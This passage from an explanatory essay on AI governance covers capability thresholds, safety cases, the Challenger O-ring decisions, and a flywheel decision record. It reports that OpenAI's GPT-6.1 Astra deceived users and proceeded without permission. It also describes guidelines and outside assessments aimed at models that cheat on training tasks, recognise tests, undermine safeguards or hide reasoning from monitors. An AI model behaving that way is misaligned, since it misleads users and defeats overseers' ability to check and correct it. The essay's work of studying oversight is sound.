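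On the same day, OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI says has become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in 2023 that developers could collectively limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year.

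OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. According to a second InfoCom article, which draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A company's models could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the thresholds, unless the other tests OpenAI proposes detected the change.

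An agreement also needs numerical limits, someone to check that they are followed and a penalty for ignoring them. OpenAI has not yet said how anyone would enforce the limits, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea".

### What is binding and who objects

None of these proposals yet legally obliges a developer to stop when its rivals do.

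| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies | Voluntary, and each company can revise its own |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Signed by the leading companies, but not a law |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Started voluntarily at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Waiting period before a model helps build its successor | A 14-day trial at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days proposed to Congress |
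| Common capability thresholds | Proposed by OpenAI, without figures |
| Standards body for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned for early 2027, according to Mowshowitz |

According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. That is a good reason to prefer laws to voluntary commitments, but it is in tension with Anthropic's own decision in February to drop its pause commitment.

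Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, attacked Amodei's November proposals. Le Pogam fears that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep out competitors, and that nobody would control the officials with the power to stop AI. These objections are about who would hold the power, and they don't show that stopping is useless. Published thresholds and independent checks would partly answer them.

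The governments that would have to agree have also objected. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The article also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. If these export controls work, they would make it safer for the US to pause alone, because it would have more time before China caught up. But they may also make China less willing to join the agreement that his third step requires. Without China, a common threshold would leave some of the most capable rivals free to continue.

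## Write down the reasons and have them challenged

A company that keeps training AI models because its rivals would carry on anyway is asking other people to trust its judgement, and so is an engineer who leaves the lid off a test pit. Outsiders can check that judgement only if they know the reasons for it. A safety case gives them those reasons, unlike a file note that only says a backup is "not needed".

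### The four parts of a safety case

In industries such as energy and transport, regulators once mostly checked whether companies had followed set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that critics questioned this approach after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because it did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, the company instead has to argue that it has achieved a particular outcome. A list of tests is not enough unless the company also explains why passing them makes the system safe enough.

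Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The table uses simpler names for some of these and applies them to the lid on the workshop's test pit.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The lid is no longer needed for this tank because the chance of a burst is below one in 500, the break-even probability. |
| Argument | If the tank is made of the right steel, the chance of a burst is one in 10,000. There is a one in 1,000 chance that it is made of a weaker steel, which would burst half the time. Together these give about one in 1,700. |
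| Evidence | A strength test on a piece cut from the same steel plate, X-rays of the welds, and a second engineer's calculation |
| Conditions of validity | This tank only, at no more than 200 bar, with a pressure gauge checked that week and nobody in the building |

A critic can now challenge specific parts of the argument. She might point out that heat from welding weakens some steels, and that the engineers tested an unwelded piece of plate. The conditions also show when the argument no longer applies, for example if a customer asks for a test at 250 bar. In an AI example from Buhl and colleagues, a developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt a model and in the software they build around it. If the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

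The system is assumed to be unsafe until the people who want to use it show otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and nobody can tell whether an argument is defensible until someone has challenged it.

Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little evidence of how well safety cases work, although most people who use them think they are effective. Writing down that a safeguard is unreliable may also achieve nothing if people keep relying on it, as happened with the Space Shuttle.

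### The Space Shuttle's second seal

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders, and each joint between them had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in, the second as a backup to the first.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the history of that backup. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had first proposed two different kinds of seal in each joint, which would respond differently during assembly. Thiokol and NASA replaced them with two seals of the same kind, partly to make the booster easier to put together, but this made a common-cause failure more likely.

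In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. They expected the pressure to squeeze the joint closed, but the joint opened, which could lift the second ring off the metal it was supposed to seal against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in 1979, but Thiokol disputed the measurements.

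People did not agree on what the second ring was for. A review committee reported in 1980 that the second ring's main purpose was to test the first and that NASA did not require a backup. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project at Marshall, later testified that this idea was "totally foreign" to him.

| Date | Official status of the joint | Signs that people still relied on the second ring |
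|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Criticality 1R: a failure could kill the crew, but there is a backup | The same entry admitted that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. |
| 17 December 1982 | Criticality 1: no dependable backup | A Thiokol engineer's supporting document also claimed that the joint would not open far enough to unseat the second ring. |
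| 28 March 1983 | NASA waives its rule requiring a backup | A senior shuttle manager involved in the waiver assumed that the second ring would work most of the time. |
| February 1985 | Criticality 1, with the waiver | A flight review called damage to the rings acceptable, partly because of "redundancy". |
| 27 January 1986 | Criticality 1, with the waiver | Thiokol argued that the second ring would seal if the first did not. |

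NASA needed the waiver because its rules required the shuttle's systems to survive a failure, and the joint was not among the few exceptions. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it less than a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Two other officials indicated in interviews that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

The managers' belief in the second ring had some basis. In August 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that the ring would seal if needed in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, was less likely to seal in the next 0.16 seconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that. The managers could therefore rely on the backup for only about the first sixth of a second, and a safety case would have listed that limit as a condition of validity.

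Temperature was another condition. Thiokol compressed a rubber ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would move in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

A further warning came on a flight in April 1985, when the first ring in one joint of the booster's nozzle never sealed and gas burned 0.171 inches into the ring. Engineers had predicted a maximum of 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who now managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July, which was supposed to hold up flights until the engineers had solved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s. The senior managers who approved launches did not know about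 the constraint or the waivers.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although a team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed. He said the constraint was left out of *Challenger*'s final flight review because of this mistake.

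### Who had to prove what on the eve of the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they would not recommend launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the cold did not change NASA's existing reasons for flying with one dependable seal.

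Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol then recommended launching.

Lund told the Presidential Commission that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers had little data on cold O-rings, so they could not prove that the joint would fail. NASA could not have proved that the joint would work either, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose the argument.

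The managers also compared the temperatures of only those flights on which the rings had suffered heat damage, and saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. According to the Commission, the 20 flights at 66°F or above had only three incidents of damage, while all four flights at 63°F or below had some. A reviewer who asked for data from every flight would have noticed the difference.

### Diane Vaughan's explanation

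The Commission put much of the blame on communication. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managors had mostly followed NASA's rules and did not think they were gambling with the crew's lives. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint was still safe enough. They then came to see that amount of damage as normal, so only worse damage alarmed them. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

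Mulloy's testimony fits her account. He agreed that nobody had originally expected any damage to the rings, that NASA had then set a limit for it, and that he had allowed flights to continue after the damage exceeded the limit.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the main problem was communication, NASA needed to make sure its senior managers heard about every waiver, but if Vaughan was right, they might have heard about the damage and still accepted it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of Thiokol's advice, although he said so after the accident. But in August 1985 NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on all the earlier damage, with a recommendation that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued.

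Better reporting might have stopped this launch, but reporting had not stopped the earlier ones. Planners can guard against the drift that Vaughan described by setting the limit before they see the damage, and by having someone who did not approve the last exception do the review.

### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

At the end of September 2026, while it had paused its most advanced training, OpenAI published guidelines for writing a safety case before an advanced RL run. The Indian Express describes three technical parts:

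- **Alignment:** Developers should clean up the training tasks so that models don't earn high scores by cheating. They should hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that it has no incentive to disguise what it is thinking. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- **Containment:** Developers should use models from their most advanced runs to attack the sandboxes and every service a model could reach, including stored copies of the internet.
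- **Monitoring:** Developers should watch for harmful actions as they happen and keep records that nobody can alter later.

Under the guidelines, another team also writes a dissenting report, so the reviewers don't hear only from the people who want the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people review the case, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, so the head of safety can stop it without persuading the others.

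Three reviewers are little better than one if they all trust the same misleading test. The dissenting report can help by pointing them to evidence that the main team left out.

How well a veto works also depends on who holds it. Thiokol had one in practice, because Hardy would not launch against its advice, but its managers gave in. OpenAI's guidelines would hold the leaders of a run accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a reason to prevent accidents but may also tempt them to play down any that happen, which is why the unalterable records matter.

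If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. The shuttle's managers, by contrast, could keep flying unless somebody objected successfully. The guidelines also call for developers to reopen a safety case when new evidence undermines it, but this would achieve little if the person in charge of the run could waive the problem, as Mulloy did.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The guidelines cover only RL training, not employees' or customers' use of a finished model. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release.

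In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wrote that fully implementing the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today", but he was not sure they would be enough.

### Developers who judge themselves

All the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model, as would an internal dissenting team. The reviewers may own shares in the company, and they know what a delay would do to its plans.

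David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay about the company in October 2026. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he thinks AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and blames their culture rather than a missing rule. He wants them to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes. If he is right about the culture, reviewers may have the power to veto a run but never feel able to use it. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

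There is some evidence that OpenAI acts on its internal reviews. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model deceived users more than the previous version did and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. But the model was a finished product that also worked less well for customers. A better test would be whether the reviewers stop a run that seems likely to succeed.

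Outside reviewers don't depend on the run for their careers, and they may notice what insiders have come to regard as normal. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz lists the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not encourage models to undermine the company's safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to do so.
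3. Models have not tried to do so while employees were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

A finding on the fourth claim affects the third. If models could hide their reasoning from the monitors, a record with no detected attempts would be weak evidence that none took place. An internal team that presented only the clean record might not mention this.

Apollo plans to publish two reports and to include in them the questions it could not answer. OpenAI has not promised it a veto, so Apollo can expose a weak argument but can't stop a run on its own.

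### What California requires when a company changes its framework

A company can also weaken its safety rules before applying them to a particular run. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

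The company does not need anyone's permission for the change. It could drop a commitment to pause, explain why, and still comply fully with this rule. But the public would see the change and could question the reasons. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't publish what the law requires or doesn't follow its own framework. That is a small sum for companies this large, so the law depends heavily on publicity.

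OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* under the law on 28 May. In it, the company commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold. These conditions correspond to the conditions of validity in a safety case.

OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, partly to cover practices the law doesn't require. So the 30-day rule may not apply if OpenAI changes only that document.

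### A decision record on one page

A small team should record who decided what about its safeguards, and why, but it doesn't need a long safety case for every one. Suppose a laboratory spins flywheels, heavy wheels that store energy, to see whether they break. A steel casing is meant to catch the pieces, and a wall of concrete blocks around it is the backup containment. In 300 tests, three wheels have broken, and the casing has held all three times.

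The next ten wheels are twice as heavy. Stacking the blocks costs £2,500 a test, and they would prevent £2 million of damage if a piece got through the casing. The break-even probability is therefore one in 800.

The team calculates that the casing will hold, but allows a one in 20 chance that the calculation is wrong. If it is wrong, the casing would fail in half of all breakages. If one wheel in 100 breaks, the chance that a piece escapes is 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/2, or one in 4,000. The team wants to leave the blocks off.

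A materials engineer outside the team puts the chance of a mistake in the calculation at one in three. She estimates the chance of an escape at one in 600, so the blocks should stay. The head of site safety asks the team to settle the matter by breaking a heavy wheel with the blocks in place, and the casing holds.

On the engineer's assumptions, there was a two in three chance that the calculation was right and the casing would hold, and a one in six chance that the calculation was wrong but the casing would hold anyway. Now that the casing has held, she puts the chance of a mistake at one in five, because the second probability is a fifth of the two combined. This lowers her estimate of the chance of an escape to one in 1,000. The blocks are no longer worth their cost on either estimate, although she still has an objection.

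| Decision record | Flywheel tests 301 to 310 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Leave the concrete blocks off, and keep them beside the casing on standby. Restacking them takes one day. |
| Outcome guarded against | A flywheel breaks and a piece gets through the steel casing. |
| Forecast | The chance is at most one in 1,000 per test, compared with a break-even probability of one in 800. |
| Weakest assumption | The casing can stop pieces from the heavier wheels. The evidence is a calculation and one deliberate breakage. |
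| Effect of removal | The laboratory saves £2,500 a test. An escaped piece could do £2 million of damage. The operators work in another building, so the forecast assumes no injuries. The blocks also protect the control cables, which the team must move first. |
| Approver | Ruth Hall, head of site safety, who does not report to the flywheel team |
| Dissent | The materials engineer wants a second deliberate breakage, because in the first one no large piece hit the casing door. Hall accepts the remaining risk but has ordered an inspection of the door after every test. |
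| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 or the end of test 310, whichever comes first. The approval also ends if the team changes the wheel design or raises the speed. |
| Trigger for restoring the blocks | Any wheel breaks, or an inspection finds a crack in the casing or movement in the door. Any operator can stop the tests, and only Hall can restart them. |
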